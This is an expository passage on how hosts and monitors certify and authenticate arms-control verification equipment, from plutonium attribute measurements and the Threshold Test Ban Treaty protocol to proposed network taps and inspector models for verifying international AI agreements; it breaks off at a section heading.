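# Agreeing in advance how monitoring equipment will be certified and authenticated, from warhead inspections to AI verification

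## Why host and monitor must trust the same equipment

Verification equipment means the instruments, seals and software that one party to an agreement uses to check that another is complying. It is hardest to design when the object being inspected is itself secret. The standard example is a nuclear warhead.

An inspector has to check a sealed container that a state has declared to hold a warhead, or plutonium from one. Nobody will open it, because the shape and composition of the contents are secret, so the inspector relies on a radiation detector next to it. In *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, Kouzes and Fuller (2001) describe a system of this kind that would show a green light if the contents passed the agreed checks and a red light if they failed. The inspector could neither see the detector's data nor touch the machine. This was a practical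 prospect, as their laboratory was then leading American work on monitoring equipment for a store at Mayak, in Russia, meant to hold up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons.

Both states have to trust the machine's green light, which is meant to confirm that a container holds a warhead. If the light turns green for something else, the owner has cheated the inspecting state. If the inspectors can work out the warhead's design from the machine's behaviour, the owner has permanently lost a secret. The same instrument therefore has to satisfy two states that want different things from it and have reason to suspect each other of tampering. The United States government convened expert groups on the problem in 1999 and 2000, and Tolk and Benz (2018) still called it a challenge in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*. The problem has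 since reappeared in proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence, where the secrets are inside a data centre.

### Host, monitor and the two kinds of trust

The host is the party whose facility is inspected, and the monitor is the party that inspects it. (Papers on AI call them the prover and the verifier.) *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz 2019) gives the usual definitions of certification and authentication. In certification, the host satisfies itself that equipment is safe to use in its facility and will reveal nothing sensitive beyond what the parties agreed. In authentication, the monitor satisfies itself that the equipment gives true and complete results and that nobody has altered it to fake compliance. Brotz reduces both to a single requirement, that the equipment have the agreed functions and no others. It is much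 harder to show that the equipment has no other functions than to show that it has the agreed ones.

Certification covers more than secrecy. In *A Dictionary for Transparency*, Kouzes (2001) includes everything the host requires before it will let the system run on its premises. Russia required one set of approvals for the equipment's performance and another for information security, under different laws and several agencies. A monitor that has satisfied the host's weapons designers may still need to convince its safety officials.

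Arms-control specialists apply the word "authentication" to both the data and the equipment, as Tolk (2015) explains in *Authentication in Arms Control*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, uses the word more narrowly. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, authentication measures give assurance that information is genuine and came from a particular piece of equipment. The agency calls its examination of the equipment's own security a "vulnerability assessment".

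An information barrier is the combination of technology and procedures that lets an instrument measure a secret object but show only an agreed, non-secret result. The Mayak designs used shielded electronics that showed only whether a secret measurement had cleared an agreed threshold. A watchdog circuit would shut the system down and erase its data if anyone opened it with a secret item in place. Chain of custody is an unbroken record, backed by seals or guards, that nobody has altered an item. Monitors depend on it heavily because their equipment may sit in the host's building for months between visits.

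### Why each side wants the last look

With ordinary nuclear material, such as waste or spent fuel, both parties can study the full measurement and argue about it. An odd-looking result warns them that something may be wrong with the detector. The monitor gets no such warning behind an information barrier. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, remark that a barrier that is good at protecting the host's secrets is just as good at keeping the monitor from seeing any evidence that could confirm the declaration. MacArthur and Wolford (2001), in *Information Barriers and Authentication*, had already concluded that the need to authenticate follows from the definition of a useful barrier.

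The same trade-off arises in small design decisions. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns hosts to consider how long a measurement takes, because a short counting time points to a stronger radioactive source. A host will therefore want to conceal the counting time or hold it constant, but the monitor then loses one of the few signs that the detector responded to the object in front of it. Erasing data after a fault also puts the monitor at a disadvantage, since the lost data might have explained the fault. Some protective features also help the monitor. Kouzes and Fuller want shielding that keeps secrets from leaking out and prevents the host from sending a control signal in.

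The monitor can try to make up for the missing data by measuring radioactive sources whose properties it already knows and checking that the right light comes on. This will catch a machine that is broken or badly designed, but not one with a hidden switch, a covert feature in hardware or software that lets equipment pass the monitor's tests and later accept items it should reject. Kouzes lists some possible triggers: an action by the operator, radiation or sound from outside, or some characteristic of the measured item itself. Tolk, Kouzes and Fuller agree that the monitor cannot rely on functional testing to reveal such a feature. A monitor that takes the danger seriously will want to remove the device, open it and examine it in private.

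The two processes conflict. Once the monitor has had the device alone, the host can no longer be sure that it contains no transmitter or hidden memory, and will want to inspect it again. Once the host has done so in private, the monitor can no longer trust the device. MacArthur and colleagues titled one of their slides "Who gets it last?" and answered that it cannot be both parties.

Brotz defines "host-provided" and "monitor-provided" by which party last had sole control of the equipment, so a commercial instrument that the host buys and prepares before the visit counts as the host's. *FPGA Authentication Methods* (Brotz and colleagues, 2017), an American and British study of programmable chips, points out that the supplier starts with more confidence in the equipment than the other party, which has to catch up before the equipment is used. In most IAEA inspections, the agency designs and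 authenticates the instrument, and the host gets an opportunity to certify it. For warheads and their materials, Kouzes and Fuller expected the opposite arrangement, with the host as supplier. Some methods can narrow this gap in confidence, chiefly letting the monitor choose at random among identical copies, but they work only if the chain of custody holds.

### Why the conflict is not hopeless

The host's requirements formally take priority. MacArthur and colleagues observe that the host demands total confidence in certification, while the monitor is supposed to accept "appropriate" confidence in authentication. They give two reasons why the imbalance is smaller than it looks. First, most such treaties are reciprocal, so the host will later be the monitor, and a state that obstructs inspectors can expect the same treatment when it inspects the other side. Second, either party can veto the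 design. An instrument that satisfies only the host will never be used, so the monitor's needs carry equal weight during the design stage.

The host and monitor also want similar equipment. MacArthur and colleagues drew up design principles for each side, and most appeared on both lists: simple and modular construction, parts that anyone can inspect, complete documentation, and no "black boxes" from the other side. The host cares more about what information leaks when something fails and what stays in memory when the power is off. The monitor cares more about seals and access, because the device is in the host's building.

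Reciprocity should discourage petty obstruction, but it does less against a state that expects to gain a great deal from cheating once. MacArthur and colleagues expressly leave aside the case of a party that is not committed to the agreement. Reciprocity is also absent where the roles are fixed. Brotz notes that in a multilateral treaty a party may monitor without ever being a host, and such a party has no reason of its own to fear rough treatment in return.

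### What the parties can settle beforehand

Acceptance criteria are the written terms on which the parties will let a piece of equipment into use. They need four parts: a requirement, a test, a pass mark, and a rule for who decides. For a warhead instrument, the requirement might be that the green light comes on only when the mass of plutonium exceeds an agreed figure. The test would set out which reference sources the parties will measure, and how often. The pass mark would be the maximum number of wrong answers allowed. The rule would cover who runs the test, who watches, who signs, and what happens when the two sides read the same result differently. If the parties leave out the pass mark or the rule, they will have to argue about it on the day of the test.

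Advance agreement can go to different depths, and it is easy to promise one and imagine another.

If the parties agree only on the criteria, they know what a device must do and how they will check it, but neither has accepted any device.

The parties may also approve a type of equipment. Engineers build to a documented design, the parties test examples against the criteria, and both accept that design for a stated use. The IAEA has a roughly similar internal procedure. It first validates equipment, confirming that it meets its design requirements and works safely and securely. It then authorises the equipment, confirming that the results are fit for the agency's inspections. Where the agency shares equipment with a state or a plant operator, the authorisation covers that specific joint use.

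Approving a type doesn't establish that the unit delivered to the facility is a faithful copy, so the parties must also approve each unit. They compare its software with a golden copy, a reference version that its owner trusts, check the seals, and run tests on site. Kouzes describes one acceptance test at the factory before shipping and another at the site, as well as a final Russian step called attestation, in which officials review the whole installed system together with the building and the operating procedures. After a repair or an upgrade, the monitor has to authenticate the system again. The parties can agree on the criteria before any equipment exists, but they need at least a prototype to approve a type and the unit itself to approve a unit.

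### Two kinds of tool for AI agreements

For AI, two different things would need approval. One is a recording device, which captures evidence of what a data centre's chips are doing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, on every link between an AI data centre and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can practically reconstruct the data, and send only those to the monitor. The monitor could later pick some hashes and require the host to produce the matching data for checking in a protected facility. The two sides' worries are nearly the same as in warhead inspections. The host must know that only hashes reach the monitor, and the monitor must know that the host cannot send the results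 of undeclared work past the tap undetected. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise expect both parties to certify and authenticate such taps, though they use other terms, by checking that the taps work as intended and contain no malicious functions.

The other tool, an inspector model, is an AI model that would judge the evidence. Cankaya and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the recorded work complies with an agreement. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft, sketches a process in which each side reruns the declared work on computers it trusts, and the parties cross-check the results and share them in a controlled way. The forum version of the draft says this would happen in an auditing environment, in effect a sealed computing room from which only an agreed disclosure leaves.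 A human inspector who read the records there would learn the host's secrets, so an inspector model would read them instead and report only a verdict. Unlike a tap's hash, which either matches the data or does not, that verdict could depend on judgment. One of the draft's sample rules is that AI developers should maintain "monitorable chains of thought", meaning written-out reasoning that an overseer can follow, and two honest examiners could disagree about whether a given model still has them.

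### The hoped-for gain, and what stands in its way

If the parties settle criteria early, each new tool could go into use once it passed, without its own negotiation. The older practice was deliberately slow. In *Authentication Procedures*, an American working group (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) concluded that the parties must define and jointly accept procedures for each application, each system and each relevant stage of its life. The group expected the monitor, the host and the facility operator to go back and forth before the procedures were final. AI hardware and models change fast enough to make such a slow process a problem. Settling criteria early may also help diplomacy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it, and that research and policy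 work done now can improve the prospects of later agreements by lowering costs and security concerns.

A government can refuse a tool for political reasons even after it has passed every test, because the government dislikes what the tool may reveal. It can do this by using the veto that protects both parties during design. Criteria agreed in advance save a negotiation only if each state gives up part of that veto and agrees to accept any tool that passes.

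Hidden functions are another problem. A device with a hidden switch can reach the pass mark because the switch is designed to behave well under test. Fixing the tests early may make this worse. Kouzes and colleagues count it as a deterrent that the host does not know all the methods the monitor will use, and a monitor that writes every test into an agreement loses that deterrent.

Criteria precise enough to apply may cover only the equipment the drafters had in mind, and broadening them to include tools that nobody has invented yet may make them too vague to use.

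## Writing requirements before the equipment exists

In October 1999, *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (Whiteson and MacArthur 1999) set out what a measuring machine would have to do. Ten months later, American scientists measured part of a nuclear weapon in front of Russian officials. The paper used "functional requirement" to mean a function the machine must perform, as opposed to a recommended way of performing it. Such requirements can be written early because they don't depend on particular parts. For example, a requirement that a display show only whether the mass of plutonium exceeds an agreed figure will still make sense after the detector behind the display is obsolete.

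A much longer specification followed in June 2001, for a machine that Russian engineers would build for the Mayak store. *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001) used "shall" for a firm requirement, "will" for a highly desirable feature and "may" for a merely desirable one. It set out the machine's functions but left some of the numbers that would decide whether the machine passed to be settled later. The threshold for mass would be a percentage of the mass the host had declared, but nobody had chosen the percentage. The two sides would decide jointly how much electromagnetic shielding was enough. On the provisional schedule, the final plan for testing at the factory was due 85 working days after the final design.

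### Carrying trust from the requirements to the machine

Brotz proposed a method for turning agreed requirements into a machine that both sides can trust. The parties start with a specific, complete list of functions. Because the list is complete, any function not on it is forbidden. If inspectors find a radio chip, for example, the supplier cannot defend it by saying that no rule prohibited radio chips.

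Engineers then develop the machine in stages, and inspectors compare the product of each stage with the product of the stage before. For a printed circuit board, the engineers first draw a schematic, a diagram of the components and how they connect. From the schematic they generate a netlist, which lists the same connections in a form a computer can read. From the netlist they work out the layout, the physical position of every part and copper track. The inspectors check that the schematic has all the functions agreed in the requirements and no others. Once it passes, they can use it as the trusted reference for checking the netlist, then use the netlist to check the layout and the layout to check the finished board. They check software the same way, comparing the source code, which programmers write, with the requirements, and then the compiled code, which the processor runs, with the source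 code.

Some of these comparisons can be exact. If the inspectors have a golden copy of the compiled code, they can compare it with the code in the device, either in full or by comparing hashes, and reject the device if a single bit differs. An exact comparison leaves very little room for doubt, but it requires a trusted version of whatever they are inspecting.

The first time through, no such version exists. Compiling the same source code with a different compiler or different settings also produces different compiled code, so two copies may not match even if nobody has tampered with either. Inspectors then have to work out what the new product does and check those functions against the reference. Brotz expects some doubt to remain even when this functional comparison finds a match. Each kind of product also needs its own tools, and many of those tools are research projects or do not exist.

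Inspectors do the hard functional comparison once, perhaps over many months, and keep the approved result as the golden copy. On later visits they need only the quick exact comparison. Much of the time the parties hope to save by agreeing in advance comes from doing the slow comparison before anyone is waiting to enter a facility.

It also carries a risk. If a saboteur adds a function when the code is compiled and the functional comparison misses it, the sabotaged code becomes the golden copy, and every sabotaged unit will match it. A saboteur needs to defeat only one comparison in the chain and will pick the least reliable. The requirements have a different weakness, because there is no earlier reference to check them against. If the drafters leave out a necessary function or describe one wrongly, every later comparison will reproduce the mistake.

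One party could also build the whole machine alone, and the other could then compare the finished machine with the requirements in a single step. Brotz allows for this, but expects the inspections to be harder and the uncertainty greater. The same applies to anything bought off the shelf, since it is already built.

### Design rules that inspectors can check

The design largely determines how hard the comparisons are. In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues included minimal functionality in their list of principles for both sides. Somebody has to find, explain and rule out every spare function. For that reason, *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001), written from the monitor's side, called for little or no operating system, no self-modifying software, and no hand-wired circuit boards, whose connections are hard to trace by eye. It also required unused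 hardware to be disabled.

The 2012 paper gives a usable standard for documentation: it should be detailed enough for an independent party to build a copy of the equipment. The Mayak specification shows how much material this takes. The contractor had to hand over circuit diagrams, commented source code, a golden copy of the compiled code with instructions for rebuilding it, X-rays and photographs of the hardware, and the purchase history of every component, including its lot number.

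For Mayak, MacArthur and colleagues specified hardware to enforce the host's rule that nothing secret may remain in a switched-off machine. The computers would start from read-only memory chips and have almost no other memory that survived a loss of power. The watchdog circuit, made of simple relays with no software, would wipe the data by cutting the power. That would also have wiped the results the monitor was entitled to keep, so the specification added a separate archive outside the barrier, fed through a one-way optical link. If a measurement failed, the monitor would see only that some error had occurred. The operators could look for the cause after removing the secret item.

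The ban on "black boxes" (parts of the design that only their supplier fully understands) covers procedures as well as components. It is the hardest rule to satisfy with modern electronics because the buyer of a processor rarely knows everything inside it.

Under the Mayak requirements, no processor was to be able to tell whether the machine was in open mode, with the doors open and screens attached for measuring harmless sources, or in the secure mode used for secret items. The monitor could watch the machine closely only in open mode, and software that could detect the mode could be written to work correctly only in that mode. A sensor in the measuring chamber would recognise specially shaped containers for harmless material and treat every other container as secret, but it was to connect only to the relay circuit.

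Engineers have disagreed about how far to follow these rules. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) describes an American team that tried the opposite approach between 2005 and 2008, using commercial hardware and software wherever it could, including a version of Windows XP. The team argued that products used worldwide are well tested and well understood, and that neither party is likely to have tampered with something an outside company made for other customers. This approach made the machine easier to build but harder to authenticate. Its software filled about 400 megabytes of a CD, while each computer in the machine demonstrated in 2000 ran from an image about the size of a floppy disk. Geelhood and colleagues had already warned that buying software without its source code may save a little money at first, but the monitor then has to pay to reconstruct the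 code. They add that if the monitor ends up unable to trust the machine, it would have been cheaper to take the host's word about the containers.

Many of the design rules are not yet acceptance criteria. "There shall be no rewritable memory that survives power loss" is nearly one, because two examiners with the same circuit board should reach the same answer. "Any operating system used shall be as simple as possible", which is close to the wording in the Mayak specification, is a firm requirement, but two honest examiners could disagree indefinitely about whether a system meets it.

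### Choosing what the machine will report

The drafters also have to decide what the equipment may show the monitor. For warheads, this is usually a set of yes-or-no results, called attributes, that come from comparing secret measurements with agreed thresholds. Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, compares this to calling something a duck because it looks, walks and quacks like one. No single attribute proves that an object came from a weapon, but few other objects would have all of them.

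Johnson gives four conditions for a useful attribute. It must help to separate the items the agreement covers from those it doesn't. The instrument must be able to measure it in a reasonable time. The parties must be able to discuss it, which is impossible if its very existence is secret. And the measurement should collect as little information as possible, in case some of it leaks. The American team wanted to check for gallium, which weapon-makers are known to add to plutonium metal to stabilise it, but dropped the idea when their detectors could not find a clear sign of gallium in plutonium samples that contained it.

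They settled on six attributes for the machine they would show the Russians:

| Attribute | What counted as a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Its characteristic gamma-ray lines stand out by at least five standard deviations |
| The plutonium is of weapons grade | Less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 |
| There is enough of it | More than 500 grams |
| It is old enough | Separated before 1 January 1997 |
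| It is not oxide | The neutron and gamma-ray signs of oxide do not both appear |
| It is symmetrical | None of eight banks of neutron detectors differs from their average by more than 15 per cent |

The presence of plutonium was easy to define. Five standard deviations is a strict test, since random noise would exceed it about once in 3.5 million tries. Most of the other thresholds were compromises between physics and secrecy. The United States had already made public that every American weapon core containing plutonium contains at least 500 grams, so using that figure as a threshold revealed nothing new. But the monitor also learned little about the actual mass, since a core could lose any plutonium above 500 grams and still pass.

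The United States publishes its definition of weapons-grade plutonium, but Russia treats the composition of its own as sensitive, so the team set the isotope threshold at a ratio of 0.1, which matched neither country's definition. This threshold also turned out to leave room for measurement error. The machine measured only a narrow band of gamma rays, and getting the ratio right to within 1 per cent would have taken far too long, so the team accepted errors of around 10 per cent. American weapons-grade plutonium lies well below 0.1 and reactor-grade plutonium is around 0.25, so an error of that size would not confuse them. Johnson warns that the machine would sometimes give the wrong answer if the threshold were close to either value.

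Oxide caused the most trouble. Weapon components are metal, but no radiation measurement directly proves that a piece of plutonium of unknown shape is metal. The team instead looked for two signs of oxide, extra neutrons and a gamma-ray line at 871 kiloelectronvolts. Both are unreliable, because impurities and moisture change the number of neutrons, and recent research had shown that the gamma-ray line can come from nitrogen trapped in the oxide as well as from oxygen. Theory could not supply the thresholds, so the team set them by measuring samples of metal and oxide. Even then, the threshold for the gamma-ray line changed. Johnson, writing a month before the demonstration, required the line to stand out by five standard deviations, while the team's later description gives three. The lower figure makes it harder for oxide to pass as metal, because the machine reports oxide only if it finds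 the line.

Small changes of wording can matter as much. The Mayak specification calls the same attribute "presence of plutonium metal", which is more than the measurement can establish. *Progress of the AVNG System* (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005) describes a machine that Russian and American engineers worked on later, and lists an isotope ratio that "exceeds" the threshold among the attributes to verify. White gives the criterion for that machine as a ratio below 0.1. Taken literally, the progress report's wording would accept reactor-grade plutonium and reject weapons-grade plutonium. This is almost certainly a slip in a conference paper, and nobody would have built the machine that way. But if the slip were in an agreed list of requirements, inspectors would have to judge everything else against it.

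### What the Russian visitors could check

The demonstration took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, in August 2000. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* explains that the United States was helping to pay for the store at Mayak, and Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium in it came from dismantled weapons. Russia regarded the isotopic composition and mass of that plutonium as classified. At Los Alamos, the United States was instead the host with a secret to protect, and the Russian delegation played the role of monitor.

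After the first visitors arrived, the Americans started the machine and calibrated it. They then measured two unclassified objects in open mode so the visitors could see that it worked correctly. One was a lopsided array of plutonium plates with a high proportion of plutonium-240, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. Next they switched to secure mode and measured a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The display showed only a yes or no for each attribute, and the pit had the characteristics the Americans had declared. A full measurement took about an hour.

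The Americans then offered to remeasure one of the unclassified objects in secure mode, to show that the results would be consistent, and let the Russians choose which one. They chose the oxide. The Americans next showed that any attempt to breach the barrier would shut the machine down. At the end, with the power off, the Russians could walk up to the equipment, examine it and question the engineers.

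This gave the visitors some evidence, because they could compare the machine's behaviour in its two modes on an object whose contents they knew, and the hosts did not make the choice for them. But the lopsided plates should have failed the symmetry test, and the oxide should have failed the oxide test. Only the pit should have passed all six tests, and the visitors could not see its data and had to rely on their hosts' word that it was a pit. A harmless object known to pass all six would have closed part of this gap, but it would have needed to resemble a weapon component so closely that the resemblance itself might have been secret.

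The Russians did not authenticate the machine either. White reports that it was certified for use in the American facility and documented "as if it was to be authenticated" by Russia. The second of the project's two official aims was likewise to persuade the delegation that an inspecting party could fully authenticate such a system. The demonstration was good evidence that a host could let a machine measure a real weapon component without giving away its secrets. It was much weaker evidence that a monitor could trust the result, because looking over a machine for an afternoon shows much less than comparing it part by part with its design documents.

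### Setting a pass mark

An acceptance test has to show how often a machine fails, which takes more than the handful of measurements that can show it works. The drafters need separate limits on how often the machine rejects good items and how often it accepts bad ones. Sensitivity is the proportion of good items it accepts, and specificity is the proportion of bad items it rejects.

Brotz uses these measures to grade the comparison methods. A "positive" result means that a product matches its trusted reference, so it is the desired result, unlike in most medical tests. To measure sensitivity, the testers put several honest designs through the same development process and count how many the method recognises as matches. To measure specificity, they tamper with designs, for instance by adding a branch to a circuit, and count how many changes the method catches. The proportion of changes the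 method misses is one minus the specificity.

The same measures apply to the detector. Johnson points out that moving a threshold so that fewer genuine items fail also lets more of the wrong items pass, and leaves the balance to be settled case by case on political and operational grounds. The Mayak specification required the expected materials to clear the thresholds by three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one genuine container in 740 would fail by chance. That requirement protects the host from false accusations but doesn't limit how often the wrong material would pass, which is the error the monitoring party cares about.

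However many trials the testers run, they cannot show that the failure rate is zero. They can put a ceiling on it. Suppose a device fails in a proportion *p* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

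(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is about *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* trials with no failures, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

The ceiling is 3/300, or 1 per cent, after 300 clean trials and 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, after 3,000, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many trials. The shortcut is inaccurate for very small numbers of trials, which require the full equation. A comparison method that caught all of three deliberate modifications, the number in Brotz's illustration, could still miss up to 63 per cent of such modifications.

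If each trial takes an hour, the longest measurement the Mayak specification allowed, 300 trials would keep the machine running day and night for twelve and a half days, and 3,000 would take more than four months. The testers would also need separate trials for good and bad items, since a machine that always showed green would have perfect sensitivity. Engineers can sometimes manage with fewer trials in open mode, where they can see the readings, estimate how widely they scatter, and calculate how often one would land on the wrong side of the threshold. The accuracy of that calculation depends on the assumed shape of the scatter. Testers who can see only red and green lights have to run all the trials and count the wrong results.

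A test that allows no failures can also reject good equipment. Suppose the parties want a failure rate below 1 per cent and require 300 clean trials. A device with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, ten times better than they need, would still fail the test about one time in four. If the parties instead allow one failure in 473 trials, they get the same guarantee, and the same device will pass about 92 per cent of the time. The parties would be wise to agree on the number of trials and allowed failures before anyone runs the test, because once a device has failed on trial 212, a proposal to allow one failure will look like a concession to its supplier.

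The same arithmetic shows that some tests that look rigorous prove little. MacArthur and colleagues wanted the Mayak machine to last at least five years, and required it to run for 100 hours at the factory without a failure. For that test, the rule gives a failure rate below 3 per 100 hours, so passing would show only that the machine ran for an average of at least 33 hours between failures. The test would reveal bad assembly, but any confidence that the machine would last five years had to come from other evidence, such as the known reliability of its parts. The team behind the commercial machine of 2005 to 2008 used that approach to calculate an 82.5 per cent chance that it would run for ten years without a replacement part.

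The more serious limit is that the 3/*n* rule assumes the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the device will meet in use. A hidden switch breaks that assumption, because whoever installed it can leave it off during all 3,000 trials. The same problem arises when testers measure how well a comparison method catches tampering, because three hundred modifications devised by the people who built the method are not a fair sample of what a hostile government would try. Brotz suggests having one organisation develop the equipment and another develop the inspection methods, so that they can test each other's work blind. That should make the modifications less predictable, though a hostile government still would not have designed them.

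### Modules for treaties nobody has written

If every new instrument needs thousands of trials and its own chain of comparisons, negotiators will rarely have time for them. A group at Sandia National Laboratories, the American weapons laboratory where Brotz worked, proposed doing most of that work once, on parts that many instruments could share. In *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020) point out that trusted equipment is slow and expensive to develop, and that each machine has usually served one purpose. The treaties it might serve do not exist yet, so the negotiators may end up wanting a different measurement, or another party may refuse the machine. By their count, only one radiation detector had ever been used in a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. It was a simple neutron counter, used under the New START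 treaty between the United States and Russia to confirm that an object was non-nuclear, as declared.

Polack and colleagues propose an architecture, a set of rules for building compatible modules. Each module does one simple job and contains its own controls, and data passes along the chain of modules in one direction only. They examined four existing detectors that work in quite different ways and found that all could be divided into about six kinds of module: a power supply, the detector, electronics that clean up its signals, a histogram builder, a processor and an output. The histogram builder sorts the signals into bins and counts how many fall into each. The processor compares those counts with a threshold or a reference pattern, and the output shows the result.

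The one-way flow is meant to stop a corrupt processor from changing the measurement. The processor is the part most likely to be a commercial chip that nobody fully understands, and it handles the most revealing data. In an ordinary instrument it also controls the detector, so it could alter the measurement if it were corrupt. In the Sandia design it receives only the bin counts and cannot send anything back up the chain. The parties could also supply alternating modules, so that each side controlled the inputs and outputs of the other's modules.

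Two years earlier, Tolk and Benz had made a separate but related proposal in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*. They identified the modules that matter most to each party and described how one party could supply such a module and the other could still trust it. They thought this approach might be a major breakthrough, and meant it to work even when the equipment needed complex programmable parts.

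Modules would speed up part of the testing. A processor module turns a list of counts into a verdict, so testers could feed it simulated data and run 3,000 trials in a fraction of the time that 3,000 plutonium measurements would take. The Mayak specification allowed simulated measurements, with the caveat that they would not test the detectors. Testing those would still require radioactive material and the time to measure it.

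An agreed architecture would specify in advance what each kind of module does, what may pass between modules, and broadly how inspectors should examine and test them. A new detector could then replace an old one without a redesign of the modules that process its output. The architecture would not specify which attributes a treaty should check, what the thresholds should be, or how many errors are acceptable. In the Sandia design, the processor takes the threshold and the analysis program as inputs, which treaty partners could supply later. This keeps the architecture flexible but leaves the politically difficult numbers to the eventual negotiators.

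Polack and colleagues also hope that the parties can trust the assembled machine once each module has been authenticated. This is the claim that most needs testing. A processor that cannot control the detector can still report a false result, perhaps when it detects a certain pattern in the counts. Shielding that is adequate for each module alone may leak where the modules join. According to Brotz, inspectors can check correctness on a piece of equipment, but completeness, meaning whether the monitor is getting all the data it should, is a property of the whole system. The Mayak specification called for tests of the complete machine as well as of each module.

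In 2020 the architecture was still a design, with prototypes to follow. Its designers described the benefits as "perceived" and had not yet worked out how many bins the histogram builder should have. With fewer bins, the processor receives less information that it could leak or recognise. But one of their four detectors reduces 1,024 channels to 16 for its analysis, while another collects 4,096 and analyses some of them. If the parties set the number of bins low to protect secrets, they may rule out a measurement that a later treaty needs.

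## Building equipment jointly and choosing copies at random

Whatever design the parties choose, who builds the equipment determines how much the other side still has to check.

If the monitor builds the equipment, the host has to certify it, and the monitor already trusts its measurements, at least until it has been left overnight in the host's building. If the host builds it, the monitor has to establish both that the design can do the job and that the particular unit supplied gives true results. The machine shown at Los Alamos in 2000 was host-built. MacArthur and colleagues concede in their 2012 paper that the monitor often has very limited opportunity to authenticate such a machine.

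When both sides develop an instrument together, neither has to work out an unfamiliar design. In *Joint Development*, MacArthur (2011) separates two questions a monitor needs to answer, "Could it work?" and "Is it working?" Joint design answers only the first, and MacArthur warns that it may give the parties a false sense of security. Design is also the easier step to share, because it is mostly discussion and work on paper. True joint fabrication is difficult. If one party supplies the instrument, the other can watch the work, receive an identical instrument, build one itself, or pick parts at random from a common stock.

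The host will usually supply the equipment. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) assumes this even for jointly developed equipment, because the host's buildings have safety, health and security rules that apply with or without a treaty. A newer proposal, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, divides the supply of a single instrument. The host provides the hardware that handles secret data, while the firmware, the software stored in that hardware, is supplied separately.

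### The monitor's equipment at a nuclear test site

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), better known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, has detailed rules for equipment that the monitor supplies. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. It entered into force in December 1990, with a protocol that let each side measure the other's larger explosions using its own instruments. The monitor could run cables down a hole near the bomb and calculate the yield from the progress of the shock wave. Cables that close to a nuclear explosion might also pick up signals unrelated to yield, so the host had good reason to examine the equipment.

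Under Section VIII of the protocol, the host does this in two stages. In the first stage, familiarization, the monitor sends a set of each kind of equipment. It gives at least 30 days' notice, and at least a week before delivery it provides a full inventory, operating instructions and electrical diagrams. The host may inspect every component. Within 45 days of receiving the equipment, it must state in writing what it approves and which characteristics of any component it finds unacceptable. The four grounds for rejection are conflict with the host's requirements for non-intrusiveness, containment, safety or security. The monitor may then submit a modified version, and the same deadlines apply.

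This amounts to approving a type of equipment, with a time limit and a duty to give reasons. But the host sets its own requirements, and the familiarization rules include no threshold for passing any of them.

In the second stage, the monitor delivers two identical sets of its main measuring equipment for a given explosion, built to the approved specifications and packed in sealed containers. The host chooses one set for use and adds its own seals to the containers. It takes the other set away and inspects it for up to 30 days without the monitor's staff present. Meanwhile the chosen set stays sealed, and the monitor's staff may check their seals and travel with it to the test site. The host can therefore inspect an identical set in private without ever being alone with the opened instruments that will make the measurement.

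The procedure for sensing cables is stricter. While the monitor watches, the host mixes the two sets, divides the items at random into two new sets, and chooses one. The host may cut up to 150 metres of cable from the set it inspects. It may also run non-destructive checks to confirm that the cables chosen for use have the same construction.

The monitor may send some items as a single set, which the host then inspects alone for up to 30 days before handing it over. The monitor's team leader has five days to "certify, in writing" that the equipment works or to report damage. "Certify" has a much narrower meaning here than elsewhere in arms control.

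Choosing between only two sets offers modest protection. If the monitor had tampered with one, the host would have an even chance of sending it to the test site and inspecting the unaltered one. The protocol addresses this risk by also letting the host inspect the used equipment, again alone and for 30 days, and by specifying that erasing the equipment's memories does not count as damage. For the recorded data, the monitor's staff prepare two identical copies in the host's presence, the host selects one, and the monitor may keep only the other.

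A monitor inspecting warheads has no comparable right, because an instrument that has measured a secret object may still contain secret information. If the monitor picks the wrong copy, it cannot correct the mistake by opening the instrument afterwards.

The protocol also covers late changes to the monitor's equipment. If the monitor alters the block diagram (the plan of how its instruments connect), the host has one day to object in writing, with specific reasons. Silence counts as acceptance. If the host objects, the monitor must return to the arrangement the host had already approved, unless the host agrees otherwise. Because the parties agreed on this default in advance, an objection cannot cause a deadlock.

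### A Russian machine built to shared specifications

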